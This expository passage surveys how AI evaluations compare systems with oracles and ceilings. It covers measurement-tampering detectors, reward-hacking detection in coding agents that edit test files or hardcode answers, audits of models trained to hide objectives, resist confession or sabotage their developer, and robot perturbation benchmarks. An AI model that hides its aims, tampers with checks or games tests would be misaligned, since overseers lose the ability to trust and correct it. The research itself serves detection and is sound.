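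Researchers still use performance gap recovered (PGR). *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines it in the same way, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies it when the supervisor labels data unlike its own training data. There, the large model did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, which makes the PGR negative in those cases.

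A ratio of differences is sensitive to the ceiling, as some invented scores show.

| Weak baseline | Method | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 81 | 90 | 21/30 = 0.70 |
| 60 | 81 | 84 | 21/24 = 0.875 |
| 60 | 61 | 63 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 60 | 62 | 63 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 60 | 64 | 63 | 4/3 = 1.33 |

In the second row, the evaluator has under-trained the ceiling model, which raises the method's PGR from 0.70 to 0.875 although the method is no better. In the last three rows, the ceiling is only 3 points above the baseline, so each point of change in the method's score moves the PGR by a third. If the baseline and the ceiling could each be off by a point, the true gap could be anything from 1 to 5 points. Evaluators who report PGR should therefore train the ceiling as carefully as the method, and report the baseline, method and ceiling scores beside the PGR, with an interval for the ratio.

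The true labels can also leak through the researchers. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against those labels many times during development. To limit this leakage, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later.

### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) used a similar ceiling for a detection problem. Measurement tampering means making several measurements indicate a good outcome that hasn't happened. In the paper's simplest dataset, a short Python program starts with a diamond in a vault. Some lines are meant to protect the diamond and others to steal it. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one example, the protector's code overwrites the functions that report the shine and the description, and the thief's code replaces the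 diamond with an equally hard rock, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

The researchers know whether the diamond is there, but the detector gets only the program, the measurements, and a "trusted" set of simpler programs whose measurements are always right. The detector's score is its AUROC at distinguishing programs with a real diamond from programs where every measurement falsely indicates one. The ceiling is the score of a model trained on the true labels.

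Several of the detectors start with a language model trained to predict the measurements, then add a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. One probe learns to recognise programs whose measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests tampering that only partly worked. The researchers then use it on programs whose measurements all agree, hoping that successful tampering looks similar inside the model.

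On the diamond dataset, four techniques beat the simple baselines. The paper's text says they did not come close to the ceiling, but its summary table lists them as close to matching it. The result was clearer on a dataset of stories in which an AI must make a profit and sometimes deceives the auditor instead. The ceiling there was nearly perfect, and the best probe was far below it. Some models trained only on trusted stories tended to rank the faked profits above the real ones.

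No technique made much progress on a dataset of programs that pass their tests but may be wrong. Roger and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of the prediction task, on which their model did poorly even when trained on the true labels. A stronger model might change that result. The researchers used the withheld labels to choose which techniques to feature, so the featured results are probably slightly too favorable.

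### Hidden tests for reward hacking

Passing tests with a wrong program is also a common form of reward hacking, in which an AI system gets credit for a task without doing it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into their programs or editing the test file. It used held-out tests, a language model judge and a check for edits to the test file to detect cheating, and compared all three with human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the held-out tests improved detection very little.

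The hidden tests contain information the agent doesn't have, but they test whether the program works, not whether the agent cheated. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking, since an honest program can have a bug that only the hidden tests expose. An agent can also edit the test file and still write a correct program.

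Suppose 20 programs pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, 12 because the agent cheated and 8 because of honest bugs. A monitor that flags exactly the 12 cheats is perfect. But if the evaluator labels every program that fails the hidden tests as cheating, the monitor appears to miss 40% of cases.

*Countdown-Code* gives its monitor the visible tests, the hidden tests and the program, and has it decide whether the program is a hack. This privileged monitor's verdicts serve as labels. In *hacktrace* (2026), by contrast, hidden tests and a judge supply the labels, and the monitor under test has access to neither. Only this second kind of monitor could work in deployment, where nobody has hidden tests for a user's new request, so the two papers' detection rates wouldn't be comparable.

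Another option is to plant a loophole in the task so that a program can record whether an agent uses it, with no judge needed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes how to do this, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the method to 89 realistic coding environments and releases 2,225 agent runs. The labels for the planted loophole should be very reliable, but the automatic check will count an agent as honest if it cheats in a way the designers didn't anticipate.

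### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Hidden tests apply to one program at a time. An auditor has the broader task of finding out whether a model has any unwanted aim, and researchers can score the audit only if they know that aim.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the language model on fictional documents describing all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

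Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. To succeed, a team had to trace the odd behaviour to the supposed errors of reward models and identify more than 90% of those errors. The table shows how long each team worked before discovering that the model had learned about them.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
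| 1 | Model's internals and training data | 1.5 | yes |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | 31 | yes |
| 3 | Training data, and conversations with the model | 10 | yes |
| 4 | Conversations with the model | more than 70 | no |

Team 1's time isn't a fair sample, because the organisers created that team after one auditor had solved the problem in 90 minutes. Comparing teams 3 and 4 is more useful. Team 3 could have used the model's internals but never did, so the main difference in access was the training data. The fictional documents made up about 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences in the main training corpus, and all three successful teams found them.

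Even so, the model could list all 52 errors when asked directly about the fictional Oxford study that catalogued them, so team 4's failure doesn't show that conversations contain too little information. Marks and colleagues are confident that team 4 could have succeeded in principle. The training data mainly saved the other teams from searching a huge space of possible questions, so team 4's failure is part of the method gap. The teams also differed in size and experience, so the hours are a rough guide at best.

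#### Telling saboteurs from harmless models

In a later game, the auditor had to decide whether each model had a planted behaviour at all. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, the AI company that employs them, and mixed these with two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results.

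The auditor classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would do one time in 32. The automated agent's report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost that evidence by averaging over thousands of them, many of which contained unrelated misbehaviour. An evaluator who scored only the agent's final report would have attributed the failure to poor detection, although aggregation caused most of it.

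The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, which made this test easier. It was still harder than a real audit in one respect, because even the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues say that the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the released ones.

#### Fifty-six models

Finding out which auditing tools work best takes more than a handful of models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models. Each behaviour had four models, which combined two ways of planting it (training on example conversations or on documents that describe it) with two kinds of training against confession. An automated investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and succeeded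 if any matched the planted behaviour.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which prompts the model with many fragments of plain text, outside the usual chat format, and collects the continuations. Tools that read the model's internals did worse than the best conversational tools.

Success rates varied widely with the training method. The average across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The best tool scored 86.6% on the easiest group. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

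### Accurate predictions that don't help

As with robots, accurate alarms don't guarantee better outcomes. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as a critic that predicts whether an agent will fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, undoing actions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%. The other two agents' success rates fell much less or not at all.

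The effect depends on how often the agent fails without help (*p*), the share of those failures that the intervention rescues (*r*), and the share of would-be successes that it spoils (*d*):

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Intervention helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, one agent failed 89.3% of the time, with *r* at about 12% and *d* at about 56%. The threshold was 82%, and the formula gives a gain of 0.107 − 0.060 = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. Intervention helped even though it spoiled more than half of the would-be successes, because the agent rarely succeeded without it.

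A perfect critic would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed, so *d* would be zero and the gain would be *p* × *r*. On HotPotQA, the same agent failed 43% of the time, and perfect prediction would have added 7.7 points. The intervention therefore rescued only about 18% of failures, and a better critic would not change that rate.

Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded almost at once. This agent's success rate was 57% with no interruptions, 51% with the critic's interruptions, and 49% with equally frequent random interruptions. With 100 questions, the 2-point difference between the critic and random interruption could easily be due to chance.

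A predictor can also reach a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks instead of failing runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that reached 0.841 on software-repair tasks using only facts available before the run began. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) cites earlier work in which predictors did well across a mix of tasks but hardly better than chance at separating good and bad attempts at the same task. The step counter that matched a perfect detector is a similar case. Vasudev and colleagues' critic may also have benefited from recognising hard tasks, since its test split contained only 21 tasks.

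#### The same risk can call for different actions

Even a correct estimate of an agent's risk of failure may not show what to do about it. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe two runs that each have a 0.82 risk of failure. A stronger model could rescue the first, but the second can no longer be saved, so the system should hand the first to the stronger model and abandon the second. No rule based only on the risk can do both.

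To measure the loss from this, they returned agents to earlier points in a run and tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting from each one. The value of each outcome included a penalty for steps and help. A controller's regret is the value of the best option minus the value of the one it chose, averaged over all the test points. The best option is picked by an oracle that sees how each attempt turned out, so its score includes luck. This inflates every controller's regret by the same amount and cancels out when two controllers are compared on the same test points.

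On ALFWorld, a controller trained to predict failure had a regret of 0.513. Zhang and colleagues kept its inputs, learning algorithm and decision rule the same but trained it to predict the value of handing over, and the regret fell to 0.094. When the predicted risk of failure exceeded 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%.

Rescaling a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't change its regret, because rescaling keeps the cases in the same order. A failure score still had a regret of 0.275 when its thresholds were chosen using the test outcomes, which no deployed system could do. A single score trained on the results of interventions had a lower regret, 0.229, with thresholds chosen without the test outcomes.

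These offline tests used an oracle expert, so help was unusually effective. In a test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 was the helper. A controller trained on the results of interventions succeeded 45% of the time and handed over to it in 35% of runs, compared with 37% and 48% for the controller based on failure risk. The benefit was small on two sets of reasoning problems.

A monitor can fail in a similar way when it predicts the wrong event. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found that probes could detect corrupted text in a chain of arithmetic almost perfectly, but these detections didn't help predict whether the final answer was right. Two of their interventions made correct runs wrong about as often as they corrected wrong ones.

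### From planted behaviour to natural behaviour

A monitor that finds planted behaviour is useful only if it also finds behaviour that nobody planted, and there is some evidence that it might. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, the auditor noticed that one benign model, acting as a monitor, had given a clearly false report without having been trained to. The judge in *EvilGenie* caught cheating by ordinary commercial coding agents, which had an easy opportunity to cheat but no planted tendency to do so. Behaviour learned in artificial settings can also spread beyond them. In *Countdown-Code*, models that learned to cheat on a toy arithmetic task also cheated on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems. In the worst case, 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks.

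Most of the evidence against this is that results depend on how the behaviour was planted. The best tool in *AuditBench* prompts models to continue plain text, and it worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from plain text. Some of its success may therefore come from recovering the training documents, and a naturally arising behaviour might have no such documents. Marks and colleagues likewise say that the fictional documents in their own game may have made the task unrealistically easy. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, while natural misbehaviour may be more diffuse. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that interpretability results on planted models depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe.

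Planted labels can also be doubtful. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models released with *AuditBench*. Only seven showed their documented behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the original model. An auditor who reported nothing unusual about one of the other six might be correct but would be scored as wrong.

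Planted behaviours aren't always easier to find, however. Marks and colleagues trained their model to resist questioning, and a model with a natural misbehaviour might not resist it. A success rate on planted behaviours could therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate for natural ones. Nobody can yet correct for this, because the number of natural misbehaviours that an audit missed is unknown. The false report in Treutlein and colleagues' game counts as a find, for example, but a success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many others there were to find. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* calls the auditors' inability to tell whether they caught everything the validation problem.

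Testing a tool on planting methods that its designers didn't use during development gives partial evidence of how it would perform on a naturally misaligned model. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 models, all with the weaker training against confession, and the tools' advantage shrank or vanished on many models with the stronger training. A naturally misaligned model could differ from those 12 by much more, so results on the unfamiliar planting methods are a better guide than the average over all 56 models.

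## How the mix of perturbations changes the result

Evaluators usually add perturbations to a test, such as dimmer light, a moved object or a delayed command. They choose which to include, how strong to make them and how often each occurs. These choices can widen or narrow the gap between a system and its oracle even if neither has changed, as the share of wet floors did in the corridor example.

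### What a perturbation touches

| What changes | Examples | Effect on an oracle that reads the simulator state |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | dimmer light, a blurred image, a reworded instruction | none |
| Hidden facts | a drawer that starts closed, a wet floor | it knows at once, but the task may take longer |
| Dynamics | a slippery floor, a delayed command | it may do worse too |
| The safety rule | a line of cones that closes off an area | none if it knows the rule |

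An oracle that reads the simulator state never uses an image, so a change in appearance can't lower its score. If such changes lower the tested system's score by *d* points and make up a share *w* of the test, the gap to the oracle grows by *w* × *d*. An evaluator can therefore widen the gap for almost any camera-based system by adding more appearance changes to the test.

These changes make up most of the perturbations in some benchmarks. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) applies 22 types of perturbation to LIBERO, a standard set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. Ten alter the images, four the wording of the instruction, and three the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper. None of these 17 changes the physical task, so an oracle that reads the state and takes its goal from the benchmark's success check would score exactly as before. The other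 five could affect its score: three disturb the robot's commands, one changes masses and friction, and one adds objects.

LIBERO-MOR has no oracle and compares each model with its own score on undisturbed runs. This works just as well for the 17 types, because the model's score drops by as much as its gap to an oracle would grow. The comparison can mislead for the other five. Delaying commands by five steps, about a quarter of a second, cut the seven models' success to between 15.7% and 44.5% of its usual level. Any controller may lose some success under that delay, and only testing a privileged controller with the same delay would show how much.

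A change of appearance can add to either part of the gap. Dim light usually leaves the scene readable, so the loss is a method gap. A mask over the camera may hide the object completely, which lowers the observation-limited optimum and adds to the information gap. Masks were the most damaging perturbation in LIBERO-MOR, where models kept on average 32.7% of their usual success. The masks covered from 10% to 40% of the image, so the loss probably shifts from the method gap to the information gap as the mask grows.

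*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) comes close to directly comparing changed facts with changed appearance. It varies whether a container is open and which way up an object is. One test changes these attributes physically, for instance by closing a drawer that the robot then has to open first. Another keeps them the same but makes the images ambiguous, for instance by showing a bowl as both upright and upside down. Six models that normally succeeded at least 92.5% of the time succeeded 37–46% of the time on the physically changed tasks and 71–95% with the ambiguous images. A privileged solver would be unaffected by the ambiguous images, but it might also fail some of the physically changed tasks, since opening a drawer is an extra step that can go wrong. Running one would show how much of the larger drop is due to harder tasks.

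The models may have scored highly with ambiguous images without interpreting them. The bowl is physically unchanged, so a policy can succeed by replaying a memorised movement. When the benchmark hid the target object, in some runs completely, the models still succeeded 81–93% of the time.

Changes to the dynamics often hurt both the oracle and the system being tested. *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026) describes robot policies that were built to read the true state and then given estimates of it from camera images. The remaining failures came largely from mismatched dynamics and contact, which better state estimates wouldn't necessarily fix. In Joy's test, the privileged script and the language model failed equally when the grip slipped. A benchmark full of slips would make a system look close to its oracle because both would do badly.

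### A filter that has to work out the rules

CORE, the filter from Ravichandran and colleagues that infers safety rules from camera images, works in three steps. First, a vision-language model lists the rules for the scene. In the second step, called grounding, another model finds the objects those rules mention, such as a wet-floor sign, in the image, and CORE uses depth readings to place them on a map. Finally, a controller makes the smallest change to the planned movement that keeps the robot in the safe area.

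The oracle has the correct rules from the start and uses the same grounding and control. A third filter uses general rules that a language model wrote in advance without seeing the place, and a fourth only avoids obstacles.

The test had 12 simulated tasks, with five runs of each. In the six unsafe tasks, the researchers placed the goal adversarially, so that the robot's ordinary controller would, for example, drive it past a line of cones or too close to a forklift. The filter succeeds if it prevents this in the unsafe tasks and lets the robot through in the six safe ones.

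| Filter | Safe tasks (30 runs) | Unsafe tasks (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Rules written in advance | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

The paper concludes that CORE rivals the oracle. Each difference between them is one run in 30, so the data are consistent with that conclusion but also with a much larger gap. CORE failed in two of 30 unsafe runs, so its true failure rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 22%, and the runs cover only six unsafe situations.

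Wrong rules caused two of CORE's three failures, and grounding caused the third. Some of the oracle's advantage came from timing. CORE's vision-language model took about 4.4 seconds to answer, and a robot moving at 0.35 m/s, the speed used in the paper's safety calculation, would cover 1.5 m in that time. In the runs that failed because of wrong rules, the model eventually produced the right rule, but too late to prevent the violation. Giving the oracle the correct rules after the same delay would separate the value of knowing the rules from the value of knowing them early.

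The oracle shares CORE's grounding, so comparing the two can't reveal faults in the grounding. Both ignore depth readings from closer than 3 m, so both would presumably miss a sign that first comes into view around a corner 2 m away. A test with many such corners would lower both scores and might leave the gap between them as small as before. This matters because grounding caused three of CORE's four failures in 30 runs on a real robot. Those runs included no oracle, but an oracle's knowledge of the rules could have prevented at most one of the failures.

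#### Changing the share of unsafe tasks

Half of the simulated tasks were unsafe, presumably a far higher share than a delivery robot would meet in a hospital. The paper gives no results for other mixes. The calculation below is not in the paper, and it assumes that the success rates within the safe and unsafe groups stay the same.

| Share of unsafe tasks | Oracle | CORE | Rules written in advance | Obstacle avoidance only |
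|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as tested) | 98.3% | 95.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 96.3% | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 92.6% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 93.3% | 99.9% |

Let *q* be the share of unsafe tasks, and suppose a violation is *k* times as bad as a needless stop. CORE needlessly stops one safe run in 30 and misses two violations in 30, while obstacle avoidance misses all of them. The two are equally good when

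(1 − *q*)/30 + 2*kq*/30 = *kq*, which gives *q* = 1/(1 + 28*k*).

If all failures count equally, obstacle avoidance, which never prevented a violation, still beats CORE when fewer than about 3.4% of tasks are unsafe. If a violation is ten times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold falls to about 0.4%. Both thresholds depend on a single needless stop. The true rate of such stops could be from about 0.1% to 17%, which would put the first threshold between about 0.1% and 16%.

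CORE's gap to the oracle hardly depends on the mix. The gap is one run in 30 in both groups, so it stays at 3.3 points for every *q* if failures count equally. An evaluator who reported only this gap would miss that CORE can be 45 points better than obstacle avoidance or 3 points worse, depending on the mix.

### Which model looks most robust

Standard LIBERO tests hardly vary. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, examined the 50 starting states of each of the ten tasks in LIBERO's Object set. The target object is in the same place every time in six tasks and moves by at most 1.9 cm in the other four. Many recent models score 97% or more on LIBERO, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, list LIBERO among the benchmarks that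 fail several of their checks for problems such as tasks a model can solve by a shortcut.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested ten models under seven types of perturbation. The table shows success rates for four of them.

| Perturbation | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 4.3% |
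| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.8% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 63.3% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 73.0% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 67.7% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.8% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 34.3% |

Six of the ten models came first under at least one perturbation. π0 beats π0-FAST on the standard tasks, but π0-FAST leads by 63.0% to 55.9% on a simple average of the seven perturbed scores. Leaving out the camera and starting-pose tests puts π0 ahead again, by 73.8% to 70.0%.

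Five of the seven types change only appearance or wording, so they couldn't affect an oracle. The robot's starting pose is harder to classify. It is part of the physical state, but the robot's joint sensors measure it, so the loss from changing it is mostly a method gap for any policy that receives those readings.

Newer models do much better. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports success rates of 69.7% with a changed camera and 66.0% with a changed starting pose, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% over the whole benchmark for a model trained only on standard LIBERO. Training on the same kinds of perturbation also helps. Fei and colleagues trained one model on a large set of perturbed demonstrations, which raised its success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% in the camera tests but only from 21.7% to 30.3% in the starting-pose tests. Once developers train on a benchmark's perturbations,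 its score is weaker evidence of how well a model handles other perturbations.

#### Moved objects

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the objects by varying distances. Success for OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 of the paper's units, while π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4. A test at 0.3 would therefore favour π0.5, but all three models would fail a test at 0.5.

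A score of zero is informative only if the task is still possible, since an object could end up out of the arm's reach. To check this, Ide and colleagues moved target objects by 4 to 12 cm and kept the 27 of 50 task-and-placement combinations where a separate model, VLA-JEPA, succeeded at least 75% of the time. On these, π0.5 succeeded 89.5% of the time and another model, X-VLA, 22.1%, although both score about 98% on the standard starting states.

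VLA-JEPA has no privileged information, so its success shows that a robot policy can do the task from ordinary inputs, which a state-reading teacher's success can't show. However, the check also discards placements where the task is possible but VLA-JEPA happens to fail. Ide and colleagues repeated the selection with other reference models, and 90 of 92 comparisons between models kept the same order.

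The result for π0.5 also depends on how many actions it carries out between observations. It succeeded on 89.5% of these placements when it carried out ten actions at a time, but on only 40.2% with its default of 50.

#### A perturbation that changed two things

LIBERO-Plus accidentally added the test's settings to the end of the instruction in 84.7% of its 10,030 variants, so a robot told to put soup in a basket also received a string of camera parameters. When Ide and colleagues removed this text, the scores of eight of ten models changed by at most 8.2 points on any of the four task sets. But SmolVLA-LP, a small model trained on LIBERO-Plus data, rose from 7.3% to 59.0% on the Object set, moving from 36.5 points behind π0 to 12.4 points ahead.

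An oracle wouldn't have processed the extra text, so more than 50 points of SmolVLA-LP's gap would have looked like sensitivity to cameras or lighting. The error also favoured any model whose actions depend little on its instructions.

Fei and colleagues concluded that models tend to ignore language, partly because OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object set with a blank instruction. That result may reflect the test scenes as much as the models. In LIBERO's Goal set, ten tasks share one scene, so a model can tell which task to do only from the instruction. When Ide and colleagues gave models a different task's instruction there, the models completed the newly requested task in 75.8% to 98.8% of runs.

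### How strong to make a perturbation

Chen and colleagues tested each perturbation at three levels. For motion blur, the table shows how much of its usual success each model kept.

| Width of the blur | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | TBD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 60.5% | 67.0% | about 68% |
| 9 pixels | 28.6% | 35.6% | about 68% |
| 15 pixels | 2.2% | 0.5% | about 68% |

At the mildest level, π0.5 and TBD-VLA look equally robust. At the strongest, one has collapsed and the other is no worse than before.

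TBD-VLA's flat results are odd, though. It lost about a third of its success under the mildest blur, but no more when the blur was three times as wide. Something else may have differed between the disturbed and undisturbed runs and lowered every disturbed score. Running the perturbation software with its strength set to zero would test this.

The levels of different perturbations have no common unit, so there is no way to say how many pixels of blur equal a delay of three steps. Even within one type, the levels may differ in kind. When LIBERO-MOR withholds the robot's joint readings, for example, the mildest level replaces a tenth of them with the previous value, while the strongest replaces all of them with zeros.

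This makes it hard to say which part of a robot system is most fragile. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) expressed each noise level as a percentage of the largest value allowed and found that actions were the most fragile. π0's success fell to 52.4% with 2.5% noise in its actions and to zero with 5%. In LIBERO-MOR, however, models kept on average 60.8% of their success when actions were perturbed, more than for images (55.4%), wording (56.4%) or the robot's own readings (54.0%). The two studies used different models and types of disturbance, so either ranking could be right for its own test. It would be more useful to measure how large each disturbance is on real robots and set the levels to match.

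### Several perturbations at once

A real robot may face poor light and a misplaced camera together. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of six perturbations on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per condition. Let *s*₀₀ be the success rate with neither perturbation, *s*₁₀ and *s*₀₁ the rates with one, and *s*₁₁ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction simplifies to

(*s*₁₁*s*₀₀ − *s*₁₀*s*₀₁) / (*s*₀₀ + *s*₁₀ + *s*₀₁ + *s*₁₁)².

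It is zero when *s*₁₁ = *s*₁₀*s*₀₁/*s*₀₀, meaning that each perturbation removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. Under this rule, OpenVLA-OFT's scores from the earlier table predict 0.597 × 0.372 / 0.971 ≈ 23% success when both the camera and the starting pose are changed. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative values, so the pairs reduced success more than this rule predicts.

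The comparison depends on how one expects independent effects to combine. Adding the two losses in points, 37.4 and 59.9, would predict no successes, so almost any result would look better than expected. Either way, tests of one perturbation at a time can't be relied on to predict the combined score.

Four perturbation types with six levels each, counting "off" as a level, already give 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) searches such a set for image, text and code models, though not for robots. It looks for combinations that badly degrade the model's performance while keeping the input close to the original, because a failure on an unrecognisable image reveals little. These two aims conflict, so the search looks for the Pareto front, the set of combinations for which no alternative does better on one aim without doing worse on the other.

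Searching for damage alone did worse than choosing at random. Arif and colleagues scored each method by the share of the front it had found, averaged over the whole search. The damage-only search scored between 0.19 and 0.38 because it drifted towards heavily corrupted inputs, while random choice scored about 0.5. TESTNAV scored between 0.65 and 0.73, but simpler searches that combined both aims into one number beat it in five of eight comparisons.

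The measure of closeness also affects which failures count. On the image task, two common measures each gave a front of 27 combinations, but 21 of the 27 used at most two perturbations under one measure, while 16 used three or four under the other.

An input's similarity to the original roughly indicates whether it still contains the necessary information. If the input is nearly unchanged, the observation-limited optimum has probably not fallen much, so a failure suggests a problem with the method. Safety evaluators should be careful with this inference, because blurring one small warning sign barely changes an image's overall similarity score but removes the necessary information.

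### Equal weights, worst cases and real frequencies

Any overall score is a weighted average Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is the score under condition *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. Chen and colleagues weight their 22 perturbation types equally. This is transparent, but it makes the result depend on how finely the designers divided each category. Image perturbations get 45% of the weight because there are ten types, while changes to the physical scene get 9% because there are two.

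Weighting the five categories equally, instead of the 22 types, makes little difference here. The seven models kept on average 57.8% of their success with equal weights for the types, and would have kept 60.1% with equal weights for the categories. Less even weights could move the average anywhere between 32.7%, if every test used a mask, and 78.0%, if every test added irrelevant objects.

A single type of perturbation can also affect a ranking. AVA-VLA and CogACT scored 95.0% and 94.0% on undisturbed runs, but 49.7% and 58.3% under perturbation. Roughly three points of the gap between the perturbed scores come from one type, which adds irrelevant clauses to the instruction. AVA-VLA almost always fails with these clauses, while CogACT mostly copes. Those three points don't matter for a robot that only receives fixed commands. Chen and colleagues similarly note that their overall score describes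 one specified mixture of perturbations, and that a deployment with frequent delays may need a different mixture.

The argument for adversarial tests is strongest when hazards are rare. If one trip in 1,000 leads towards a hazard, 60 trips sampled at their natural frequency have a 94% chance of including none, and an evaluator would need about 30,000 trips to see 30 hazards. Ravichandran and colleagues got 30 from 60 runs. Natural frequencies may also be unknown, change after deployment, or be controlled by someone who wants the system to fail. An adversarial test estimates how often the system fails once a hazard is present. If the conditions are chosen by a search, such as an automatic search for scenes where the system does much worse than a better policy, the test estimates something closer to the worst case, though the search may miss worse cases.

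But a test made up only of hazards can't detect excessive caution, because a robot that never moves would prevent every violation in the unsafe tasks. A test weighted by real frequencies estimates the average outcome in use, including needless stops, which an operator needs to know before deciding whether to install a filter. Its accuracy depends on how well those frequencies are estimated, and a low average failure rate can hide a system that fails every time in one rare situation. If one task in 1,000 were unsafe, obstacle avoidance would have a 99.9% success rate despite failing every unsafe task.

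Evaluators can combine the two by running many hazard tests and then weighting the results by how often hazards occur in use. If one trip in 1,000 is unsafe, CORE's two failures in 30 imply a violation about once in 15,000 trips, with a plausible range from about one in 4,500 to one in 120,000. This assumes that the adversarially placed goals are about as hard to handle as the hazards a robot meets in ordinary use. If they are harder, the estimate is too pessimistic. Publishing the oracle's and the system's results separately for each condition lets an operator repeat the calculation with local frequencies.

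## Choosing test environments by the gap to an oracle

Designers usually pick perturbations by hand, but a program can also search for environments in which an agent does badly. The environments it finds depend on the quantity it maximises. Several methods maximise regret, the amount by which the agent falls short of the best possible score in that environment.

A level is one setting θ of an environment's free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. If *U*(π, θ) is the average score of policy π on that level, then

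regret(π, θ) = max { *U*(π′, θ) : any policy π′ } − *U*(π, θ).

The best policy π′ can be different for each level. Even if it has only the agent's sensors, it can head straight for a hidden goal, because it only has to work on that one level. The average regret over a mix of levels is therefore the gap between the agent and an optimal oracle that knows which level it is in.

### Why a search for failures finds impossible cases

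The simplest search is for the levels where the agent scores lowest. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, tried this with a maze generator, which learned to put the goal where no path could reach it. In another test, the generator pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the generator could use its full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

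*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) measured this drift in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. About 18% of the ordinary random mazes had no path to the cheese. When a search kept the lowest-scoring mazes, the share rose to around 80% for most training mixes.

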